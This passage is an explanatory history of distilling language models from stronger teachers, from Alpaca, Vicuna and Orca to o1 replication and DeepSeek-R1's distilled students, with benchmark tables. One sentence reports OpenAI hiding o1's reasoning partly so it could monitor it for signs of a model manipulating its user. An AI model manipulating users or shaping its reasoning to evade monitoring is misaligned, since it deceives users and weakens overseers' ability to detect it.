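To build GPT4All, the company Nomic AI took prompts from three existing public datasets, including questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and sent them to GPT-3.5-Turbo between 20 and 26 March 2023 (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, *GPT4All*, 2023). The team received about a million answers. They removed refusals, malformed answers and very short ones, and dropped one of the three datasets entirely because so many of its prompts produced one-word replies. This left 437,605 pairs of prompts and answers. They again used LLaMA 7B as the student and fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

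LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and other universities, announced *Vicuna* on 30 March 2023. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, so they did not have to query ChatGPT themselves or pay for its answers. The conversations contained real users' questions and follow-ups, whereas Alpaca was trained only on single exchanges. LMSYS also raised the maximum length of a training example from 512 tokens to 2,048. The fine-tuning cost about $300.

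Koala, from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab (BAIR), followed on 3 April and was also based on LLaMA 13B. Documentation quoted in the European Open Source AI Index describes Koala's training data as conversations freely available on the web, especially ones with ChatGPT and similar closed models. Meta's licence did not let BAIR publish LLaMA's weights, but BAIR's download page offered the difference between Koala's weights and LLaMA's. Anyone who already had LLaMA could add this difference to its weights to get Koala.

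The costs of the datasets vary widely:

| Data | Teacher | Examples | Cost of answers | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 (also the student) | 82,439 | about $600 | 0.73 cents |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 | under $500 | under 0.96 cents |
| GPT4All | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 437,605 after filtering | about $500 | 0.11 cents |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT | 70,000 conversations | none | none |

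The recipe also spread to other languages. *Chinese-Vicuna* (2025) combines two large datasets, Guanaco and BELLE. Guanaco extended the tasks used for Alpaca with multilingual versions and contains 534,530 examples, which cost $6,000, or 1.1 cents each. BELLE contains about 500,000 Chinese pairs from ChatGPT.

### A better teacher for the same prompts

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day after Alpaca appeared. By April, Peng and colleagues had published a new version of the Alpaca data with answers from GPT-4. *FANNO* (2024) lists the new version at 52,002 examples, the same as the original. Peng and colleagues also made a Chinese version by having ChatGPT translate the instructions and GPT-4 answer them in Chinese, according to *Towards Better Instruction Following Language Models for Chinese* (2023).

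The two English datasets use the same prompts, so comparing them can show the effect of a better teacher. *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) reports MT-Bench scores for one student, the open-weight base model Mistral 7B. MT-Bench is a set of conversation questions, and GPT-4 grades the model's answers out of ten. Mistral scored 5.67 when fine-tuned on the original Alpaca data and 6.56 when fine-tuned on the version with GPT-4's answers. Because GPT-4 was both the better teacher and the grader, the comparison may favour answers that resemble its own.

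The paper's own method is another reason for caution. Its training data does not consist of instructions and answers, yet 10,000 examples from Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, raised the same student's score to 6.87. Like the Self-Instruct results, this suggests that a well-pretrained student needs little help to start behaving like an assistant.

### Vicuna's "90%"

Vicuna was best known for LMSYS's claim that it achieved more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard. In a note to that figure, LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

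LMSYS used GPT-4 to generate questions in eight categories, such as role-play, programming and estimation problems, and selected ten from each. It then gave GPT-4 Vicuna's answer to each of the 80 questions alongside another model's, and GPT-4 gave each answer a mark out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. LMSYS added up each model's marks, for a maximum of 800.

| Vicuna's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
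|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, not fine-tuned | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca 13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna scored 638 in total against ChatGPT's 693, or 92%, but this percentage is a misleading measure of the difference. LLaMA earned 74% of Vicuna's total without any fine-tuning as an assistant, so most of the scale lies below anything a user would want. Vicuna's total also ranged from 638 to 704 depending on its opponent, so the scores were partly relative. Vicuna compares less favorably when questions are counted instead, because GPT-4 rated its answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of them and worse on the other 55%.

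LMSYS acknowledged that GPT-4 was a poor judge of programming and mathematics, and called this method of evaluation neither rigorous nor mature. It also acknowledged that Vicuna was weak at reasoning and mathematics and sometimes got facts wrong. Still, the table is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers to Alpaca's by a wide margin. LMSYS thought Vicuna's answers were more detailed and better structured.

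### Scores on reasoning questions

Anand and colleagues tested many of these student models on seven sets of common-sense and science questions, such as choosing which of four endings best fits a description. The scores do not depend on how pleasant an answer is to read.

| Student | Base model's average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT4All 7B | 61.0 | 60.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 61.0 | 61.0 |
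| Vicuna 13B | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| Koala 13B | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT4All-Snoozy 13B | 63.0 | 65.3 |

Alpaca's teacher, text-davinci-003, averaged 75.7. Alpaca closed about a tenth of the gap between LLaMA 7B and this teacher, although five people had judged its answers to be as good as the teacher's. Most of the other students scored within a point of their base models. The same happened when Nomic switched to GPT-J, an older base model licensed for commercial use. GPT-J scored 58.4, and successive versions of the student scored between 57.8 and 58.6.

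Snoozy gained the most, 2.3 points, but its training data also included the dataset that the software company Databricks had used to train its model Dolly. By August 2023 the best model in the table, Nous-Hermes2, had scored 70.0. It was built on Llama 2, a newer base model from Meta.

These tests are biased too, because they measure little of what fine-tuning is meant to improve. Base LLaMA could pick the right ending to a sentence but would make a poor assistant, and the student models were far more useful. But if the students had also acquired their teachers' general reasoning ability, their scores should have risen by more than a point or two.

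### The "no moat" argument

Many people nevertheless concluded in the spring of 2023 that a company could not keep a lead by selling access to a model and hiding its weights. Investors call a lasting advantage of this kind a moat.

The day after Alpaca's release, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued on Twitter that companies offering broad access to a model, even through a paid API, were giving away their "business crown jewels", as quoted in The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*. He wrote that a competitor could collect the outputs and nearly clone the model without building a fine-tuning dataset. He considered a legal ban on selling such clones untested, and expected that if it succeeded, people would share the weights on BitTorrent instead. He concluded that AI companies would make profits only if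 they had some advantage other than their model's capabilities, did not expose their model's inputs and outputs, or could successfully sue the imitators.

Alpaca was good evidence for Yudkowsky's argument about the value of fine-tuning, because building a usable assistant had taken only a few hundred dollars. But the argument assumed that the competitor already had a strong base model, so it applies much less to a company whose advantage comes from pretraining a better base model than anyone else's.

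A Google engineer took the idea further in an internal document that someone leaked on a public Discord server. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May 2023 in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Daniel (2023), in *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, identified the author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer who had circulated the document inside Google in early April.

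Copying by distillation was only one part of Sernau's argument. LLaMA's leak had given everyone a capable base model. LoRA let people fine-tune that model for about $100 and stack one another's improvements instead of starting again. Small, carefully chosen datasets, some made from the outputs of existing models, worked well and were free to use. Sernau thought thousands of quick experiments on small models would eventually outweigh the advantage of size. He wrote that the best open models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and that customers would not pay for a restricted product if a free one was about as good. He wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models and work with outside developers.

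The evidence for near-equality was thin. Sernau cited Vicuna but called its evaluation suspect. He put more weight on Koala, which BAIR's human judges preferred to ChatGPT, or liked equally, more than half the time. That figure counts every tie in Koala's favor, and with enough ties ChatGPT could also score more than half by the same method. He also cited Open Assistant, which people preferred to ChatGPT 48.3% of the time. Like Alpaca's, all these results depend on which questions people ask and what they notice in the answers.

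Anand and colleagues' tests gave little support to the claim that fine-tuning would make up for size. LLaMA 13B scored 12.7 points below text-davinci-003, and none of the students in the table above closed that gap by more than 2.3 points. The open developers also still relied on someone else for pretraining, so their models could advance quickly only as long as a large company kept supplying better base models. Sernau recognized this dependence and named Meta as the one clear winner because so many people were improving its model for free.

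Patel and Ahmad published the memo with a note saying that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions. Meanwhile, two of Koala's creators, Arnav Gudibande and Eric Wallace, were working with colleagues on a controlled test of how much models learn from training on ChatGPT's outputs.

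## Tests of the ChatGPT imitations, 2023

In May 2023, the same month as the "no moat" memo, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley released the preprint *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. The developers of Alpaca and Vicuna had each tested a finished model. The Berkeley group instead trained a series of student models, varying the amount of ChatGPT data and the base model separately to see which made a student better.

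### How the experiment worked

The researchers used GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B as student models. Their main dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, used answers that were already online, as Vicuna's dataset had. It combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public collection that compares ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They trained the models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data.

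The researchers also built narrow datasets. One, NQ-synthetic, targeted Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions about Wikipedia subjects. To make it, they showed ChatGPT five trivia questions with short answers, asked for more of the same kind, and repeated this until they had 6,000 question-answer pairs. For another, they had ChatGPT summarise 200,000 passages.

Besides Natural Questions, the researchers tested the students on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They also had 71 crowd workers compare the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They left out programming prompts because crowd workers could not reliably judge the answers, which probably improved the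 students' results.

### High ratings, flat scores

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The trends were the same when GPT-4 judged the answers, though it favoured ChatGPT somewhat more. But the ratings soon stopped rising as the researchers added imitation data, and the benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. LLaMA 13B answered 20% of Natural Questions correctly before training on ShareGPT-Mix and 15% afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Using a larger base model raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores.

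Some of that fall may come from how the student models phrased their answers. Natural Questions requires an exact match with a reference answer, so a correct but chatty reply counts as wrong. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training data conflicted with this kind of test.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) tested a dozen fine-tuning datasets the following month, including a larger ShareGPT dataset, and reported more positive results. Training on ShareGPT conversations raised LLaMA 13B's score from 42.3% to 49.3% on MMLU and from 14.5% to 27.0% on GSM8K. The MMLU gain could partly reflect a better grasp of the format, because the prompts contained no worked examples. That explanation is less likely for GSM8K, where the untuned model was given eight worked examples before each problem. These results suggest that broad imitation data can sometimes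 improve measured ability, although training on Alpaca's data lowered the GSM8K score to 9.5%.

They did confirm that the base model matters most. Gudibande and colleagues had compared models of different sizes, but GPT-2 was also several years older than LLaMA. Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned four models of nearly the same size on one mixture of human-written and GPT-generated data, then averaged their scores on six tests:

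| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 22.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

LLaMA 13B scored 45.2 with the same fine-tuning data, so better pretraining helped about as much as nearly doubling the model's size. Even the best student on each test, among models of up to 65 billion parameters, averaged 87% of ChatGPT's performance and 73% of GPT-4's.

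### Style without content

Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT and the best imitation model how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Both answers begin with an overview, give a numbered list of differences and end with a summary. ChatGPT's answer correctly explains that actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is and so makes learning more stable. The imitation model's answer says that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but the standard algorithm has no critic. The rest of its list is no better, but someone who doesn't know the subject would have trouble telling which answer to trust.

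The researchers also measured how closely the students' style matched ChatGPT's. For comparison, they generated a second ChatGPT answer to each prompt, since even two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt don't match perfectly in style.

| Measure | LLaMA | Student, 20 million tokens | Student, 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
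| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation models had fully acquired the authoritative tone after 20 million tokens, and they came close to the limit on the other measures by 150 million. This explains how raters could like models whose factual accuracy had not improved.

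Some of the copied behaviour was useful. On RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to draw offensive continuations from language models, the students' output became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT data. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic output, and the students copied how it declines to produce it.

### One task at a time

The narrow datasets worked much better on the tasks they covered. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

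| Model | Natural Questions (% correct) | News summaries (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 22.1 |
| with ShareGPT-Mix | 10 | 28.7 |
| with narrow data | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 27.3 |
| with ShareGPT-Mix | 15 | 30.7 |
| with narrow data | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

After training on 6,000 question-and-answer pairs, LLaMA 13B closed 7 of the 11 points between itself and ChatGPT on Natural Questions. LLaMA 7B trained on the same data beat the untuned 13B model, so someone copying a model for one task may gain more from well-chosen data than from training a larger model. Broad data also improved the summaries, and narrow data improved the 7B model's summaries by only half a point more than broad data did.

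The Natural Questions result probably came largely from teaching the student model to give answers in the expected form, rather than from teaching it new facts. The six thousand short answers used for fine-tuning are unlikely to include the answers to most of the test questions, so many of those answers were probably stored in the model already.

### Bringing out what pretraining put there

Gudibande and colleagues proposed that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning trains it to use that knowledge. LLaMA 13B was pretrained on a trillion tokens, over 6,000 times as many as the largest imitation dataset contained. They thought that getting such a model to match ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and diverse imitation dataset, closer in size to the pretraining data, and doubted that this was feasible or worthwhile.

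Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, reached a similar view that month without imitating any model. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on just 1,000 examples, mostly questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, plus a few hundred they wrote or edited themselves. Crowd workers rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of 300 prompts, Bard's on 58% and text-davinci-003's on 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a 65B model trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. In a separate test, training LLaMA 7B on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve it.

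Zhou and colleagues called their explanation the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. The Self-Instruct results had already suggested this.

But LIMA's success was measured by people's preferences, which Gudibande and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) compared preferences with accuracy by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time.

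The researchers also sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as they added thousands more. This continued improvement in reasoning is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning teaches only style, unless "bringing out" an ability can itself take a lot of training.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made this measurable by defining a task's complexity, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model's weights to reach a chosen score. Nobody can compute the shortest program, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit. On some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes, including its data, achieved strong performance. Getting the best scores from models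 that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training made the programs much shorter. So a student model may need very little information from its teacher for one task and a great deal for another, even when the ability is already present in some form.

### Learning to guess

Gudibande and colleagues also warned that imitating a better-informed model might do harm. John Schulman of OpenAI had made this argument in a talk, and Goldberg (2023) wrote it out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* and applied it to copies of GPT models.

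Suppose a teacher model always gives the correct home town of minor politicians. A student model that lacks these facts can memorise the training examples, but this won't help with new names. It can still learn to answer such questions with the name of a town. If 5% of the answers are Chicago, the student's loss on new names is lowest when it answers Chicago 5% of the time. The training doesn't teach it to answer "I don't know", because the teacher never gave that answer. The student can also learn to decline questions it could have answered, because the teacher declined them. Gao (2021) had described the general problem earlier in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, where an imitator with less information than whatever it imitates guesses the missing information and then acts as confidently as if the guess were known to be correct.

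Goldberg proposed reinforcement learning as the remedy, because a model trained this way writes its own answers and gets low scores when it makes things up. One reader asked for experimental evidence, objecting that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models with only supervised fine-tuning had made things up less often than those with reinforcement learning.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on facts it doesn't know leads it to hallucinate, or make up false statements. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, factual questions, using ten different prompts for each question and sampling several answers to each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and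 tested it on other questions.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had memorised everything and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple formula fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

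Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the dataset. If half the dataset is known and half unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score 40.6%, and one that has learned everything should score 36.4%. In the experiment, accuracy fell by the same 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%. When the model was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on questions the base model had reliably answered fell much further, from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

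When the researchers replaced the unknown answers in the half-and-half dataset with "I don't know", the model declined about 40% of the test questions, got 61.8% of the rest right, and didn't lose accuracy with longer training. The version trained on real answers never declined a question, as Schulman's argument predicts.

It is less clear that this explains the falling scores of the ChatGPT imitations. Gudibande and colleagues trained their student models for one pass through the data, but the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment came much later in training. That experiment also tested only one model, on short factual answers.

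In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer open-weight models. Accuracy on facts the models already knew fell by about 15 percentage points. To find the cause, they taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others with random codes. Training on a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes lowered it by at most 4. The model knew neither kind beforehand, so both should have done similar harm if it had simply been learning to guess. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece can make the model place Milan there too.

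Kaplan and colleagues therefore attribute most of the forgetting to interference between similar names. They reduced the forgetting to about 2 points by penalising the model for drifting from its own earlier output probabilities, and the model still learned the new facts. Fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples also caused up to 7.4 points of forgetting, which the same penalty cut to 1.7. The damage to existing knowledge is thus largely avoidable. Answering every question is a separate problem, because a student model can learn that habit without forgetting anything.

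### Orca and explained answers

In June 2023, Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft responded to the pessimism about imitation with Orca, a student model based on LLaMA 13B and therefore no larger than the largest in Gudibande and colleagues' experiment. They argued that earlier students had learned too little because their training data contained the teacher's answers but little about how it reached them.

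According to Wolfe's *Orca*, a newsletter article about the paper, the researchers took millions of prompts from FLAN, a large public collection of language tasks. They added an instruction to explain the answer in detail, often step by step, and sent the prompts to ChatGPT and GPT-4. This produced five million answers from ChatGPT and one million from GPT-4, and took weeks because of limits on the rate of requests. They trained Orca on ChatGPT's answers first and then on GPT-4's, which were longer and harder to learn from. Training in this order worked better than mixing the two sets.

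GPT-4 rated Orca's answers to open-ended prompts at 95% of ChatGPT's quality and 85% of GPT-4's, well above Vicuna's. The reasoning tests are better evidence than these percentages, which deserve the same suspicion as Vicuna's own. Vicuna had fallen far short of ChatGPT on difficult benchmarks, whereas Orca came close to ChatGPT or passed it on nearly every topic in AGIEval, a set of questions from standardised exams, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Orca was still well behind GPT-4 on almost everything, and behind ChatGPT on long texts.

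Orca achieved the broad imitation that Gudibande and colleagues had doubted was feasible, using far more imitation data than they had. Its success fits their claim that broad imitation needs a huge and varied dataset, but undermines their advice that open developers should focus on better base models. Orca changed both the amount of data and the kind of answer, so its overall result doesn't show which mattered more. Experiments by Wang, Ivison and colleagues provide some evidence that the explanations helped. LLaMA 13B's score on GSM8K rose from 14.5% to 40.0% after training on 100,000 examples with reasoning written by people, compared with 27.0% after training on ShareGPT. But the same data did little to improve its performance as a general assistant.

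### How far the 2023 results reach

The tests showed fairly clearly that models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, trained on tens of thousands of ordinary chat answers, could copy ChatGPT's manner almost completely and its performance on a chosen task to a large extent, but not its general knowledge or reasoning. Preference ratings did not reveal this gap. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company with the best base model was fairly safe from imitation, while one that had only fine-tuned a public model was exposed. This conclusion depends on how good the public models are and on three features of the experiments that later changed.

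One factor was the size of the student models. Raghavendra and colleagues found that 70B Llama models started ahead of smaller ones and often gained more from additional fine-tuning examples. The same imitation data can therefore become more useful as stronger open-weight base models appear. A small student may still struggle to learn from a much stronger teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reports that the benefits of a stronger teacher can outweigh this problem, but advises developers to check first that distillation improves the student at all.

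The 2023 student models also learned only by supervised fine-tuning. Gudibande and colleagues called this a limitation because a copier could use the teacher to score the student's own answers. Goldberg suggested having a model compare the student's answer with a reference answer, which would remove the need for human raters. By 2025, Ye and colleagues had added reinforcement learning to their training on GPT-5-Chat's answers.

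Most of the early imitation data gave answers with little of the reasoning behind them. Orca's explanations were a step towards the reasoning traces that later developers used. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) tested what such training adds by counting how often a model solves a problem at least once in many attempts. A student that learned only new reasoning patterns improved from 60% to 68% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, but it could solve no more problems than before when given enough attempts. A student distilled by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. The paper attributes the difference to new knowledge that the student acquired from the teacher's data.

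## Training on reasoning traces, 2024–2026

Orca's teacher models were prompted to explain their answers. The reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 did so without such prompts and at far greater length, often writing thousands of tokens as they tried one approach, found an error and tried another. These reasoning traces are usually better training data than the answers alone, and OpenAI hid its models' traces from the start.

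### What a worked solution adds

Suppose a student model is learning multiplication, and one of its training problems is 17 × 24. If the example contains only the answer, the student must produce "408" straight after the question. When it gets a digit wrong, training makes 408 more likely but gives no clue about which step failed, and the student may simply memorise the result. A worked solution could read:

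17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408

Each step is now something to learn. For a question $x$, working made up of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and an answer $y$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}) \;-\; \log q_\theta(y \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

For a multiplication problem, a training example with only the answer gives a loss with one term, $-\log q_\theta(y \mid x)$. This term is hard to reduce because the student model has to do the whole calculation at once. If the example includes the working, the answer's term is easy to reduce because only an addition remains, and the other terms in the loss train the student to write the earlier steps. The student then writes similar steps when it gets a new problem.

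Arithmetic is also easy to check, so a copier can collect several solutions to each problem and keep only those with the right answer, a procedure called rejection sampling.

| Teacher's working for 17 × 24 | Result | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68 | 408 | Yes |
| 340 + 58 | 398 | No |
| 350 + 58 | 408 | Yes, although both products are wrong |

The last row shows why checking the result is not always enough. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a contest in which more than 5,000 people fine-tuned the same open model to solve puzzles. It recommends checking every step with a solver or a set of rules, then repairing or rejecting the traces that fail. The winning team invented its own problems and trained on solver-generated traces.

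*Distilling the Essence* (2025) measured how much each part of a training example contributes by leaving the prompt, the reasoning or the answer out of the training loss in turn. Leaving out the answer made little difference, so a student model that has learned the reasoning evidently needs hardly any training on the answer. Leaving out the reasoning made the student drastically worse, though some of that drop is unsurprising, because a model that isn't trained to write out its reasoning will do it badly in a test.

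### The attempt to copy o1

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, having used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from customers and showed them a summary written by a model. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company explained that it might want to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating its user. Monitoring would work only if OpenAI did not train the reasoning to look acceptable, and the company did not want to show users reasoning without that training. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body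 of leading AI developers, described reasoning traces as a prime target for unauthorised distillation.

A group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had a rough copy of o1 within ten weeks. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) took olympiad-level problems with numerical answers and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the existing solutions in more detail. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the rewritten solutions, then on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1. They did not fully disclose how they obtained the o1 solutions, citing OpenAI's terms of use. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), the group prompted o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, to expand its summaries to try to reconstruct the reasoning behind them.

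| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, the early public version of o1 | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| o1-mini, the teacher | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |
| Student, Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |

The claim in the paper's subtitle that the student surpassed o1-preview is based on a lead of one problem on AIME. OpenAI reported an average of 44.6% for o1-preview on that exam, or 13.4 problems out of 30, which would put o1-preview ahead. The student scored far below its actual teacher, which was better at mathematics than o1-preview.

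The student was also good at mathematics before it was trained on o1's solutions, and Huang and colleagues chose the base model for that reason. Alibaba's fine-tuned version of the base model solved 9 of the 30 problems when the company released it in September 2024. By that rough comparison, the rewritten solutions and the o1 data together raised the score by about four problems, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

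The data was probably cheap. OpenAI charged $12 per million output tokens for o1-mini that autumn, including hidden reasoning tokens. If a training problem took as many tokens as the average AIME problem, about 9,900, each solution cost about 12 cents and ten thousand cost about $1,200.

The group also trained a more general student, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to see whether mathematical reasoning would help with other tasks. They selected about 5,000 of o1's solutions that contained reflection and self-correction, and had GPT-4o mini translate them into Chinese, which made 10,750 examples in the two languages. The student's scores on two sets of general questions rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2. Its factual accuracy fell from 10.6% to 10.4% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and from 69.1% to 62.7% on a Chinese test. Gudibande and colleagues had found the same pattern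 in the ChatGPT imitations. Reasoning traces for mathematics contain few facts about other subjects, so the student could learn little factual knowledge from them.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as o1 on many mathematics and reasoning tests. Its traces were visible, and its licence allowed anyone to train on them. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models, which let outsiders see how well the method worked when the teacher's owner used it with full access to its reasoning traces.

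R1 began with a version called R1-Zero, which was trained to reason without a teacher model or worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the developers gave their base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct results and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began to write longer working and to interrupt itself with the word "wait". Microsoft AI (2026) likewise used reinforcement learning to teach MAI-Thinking-1 to reason, with no earlier exposure to reasoning traces. A developer with a strong base model and enough computing power can therefore train a reasoning model without anyone else's traces.

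The training method shows why a weaker model might still need them. For each question, the program samples a group of attempts and gives each a reward $r_i$. It then computes how much better or worse the attempt was than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question. Suppose one is correct and earns a reward of 1, and the other 15 earn 0. The correct attempt gets $A = 3.87$ and each wrong one gets $-0.26$, so the model shifts strongly towards the solution that worked. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail on all 16 attempts in 85% of groups ($0.99^{16} = 0.85$), whereas a teacher's trace gives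 it a correct solution immediately.

DeepSeek made the smaller models by fine-tuning six open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Roughly 600,000 of the samples were reasoning traces, selected by rejection sampling, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other ordinary tasks.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
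|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The reinforcement-learning row comes from a direct comparison. DeepSeek trained the same 32B base model with the method it had used for R1-Zero, for more than 10,000 steps. The result scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. ByteDance later reached 50% from the same base model in about half as many steps, so DeepSeek's run was not the best possible, but ByteDance's score was still more than 22 points below the distilled version's.

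DeepSeek estimated that computing cost about $10,000 for the supervised training data and about $202,000 for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. Neither figure includes the cost of pretraining the base model.

Much of the 32B student's gain seems to have come from the traces. Its base model reached 47% with reinforcement learning alone, but scored much higher when trained on the traces. This fits the result in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, where one of DeepSeek's students beat its base model at every number of attempts. A much longer reinforcement learning run might eventually have found the same solutions, but that hardly matters to someone deciding whether to copy, because training on the traces costs so much less.

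### A thousand traces or a million

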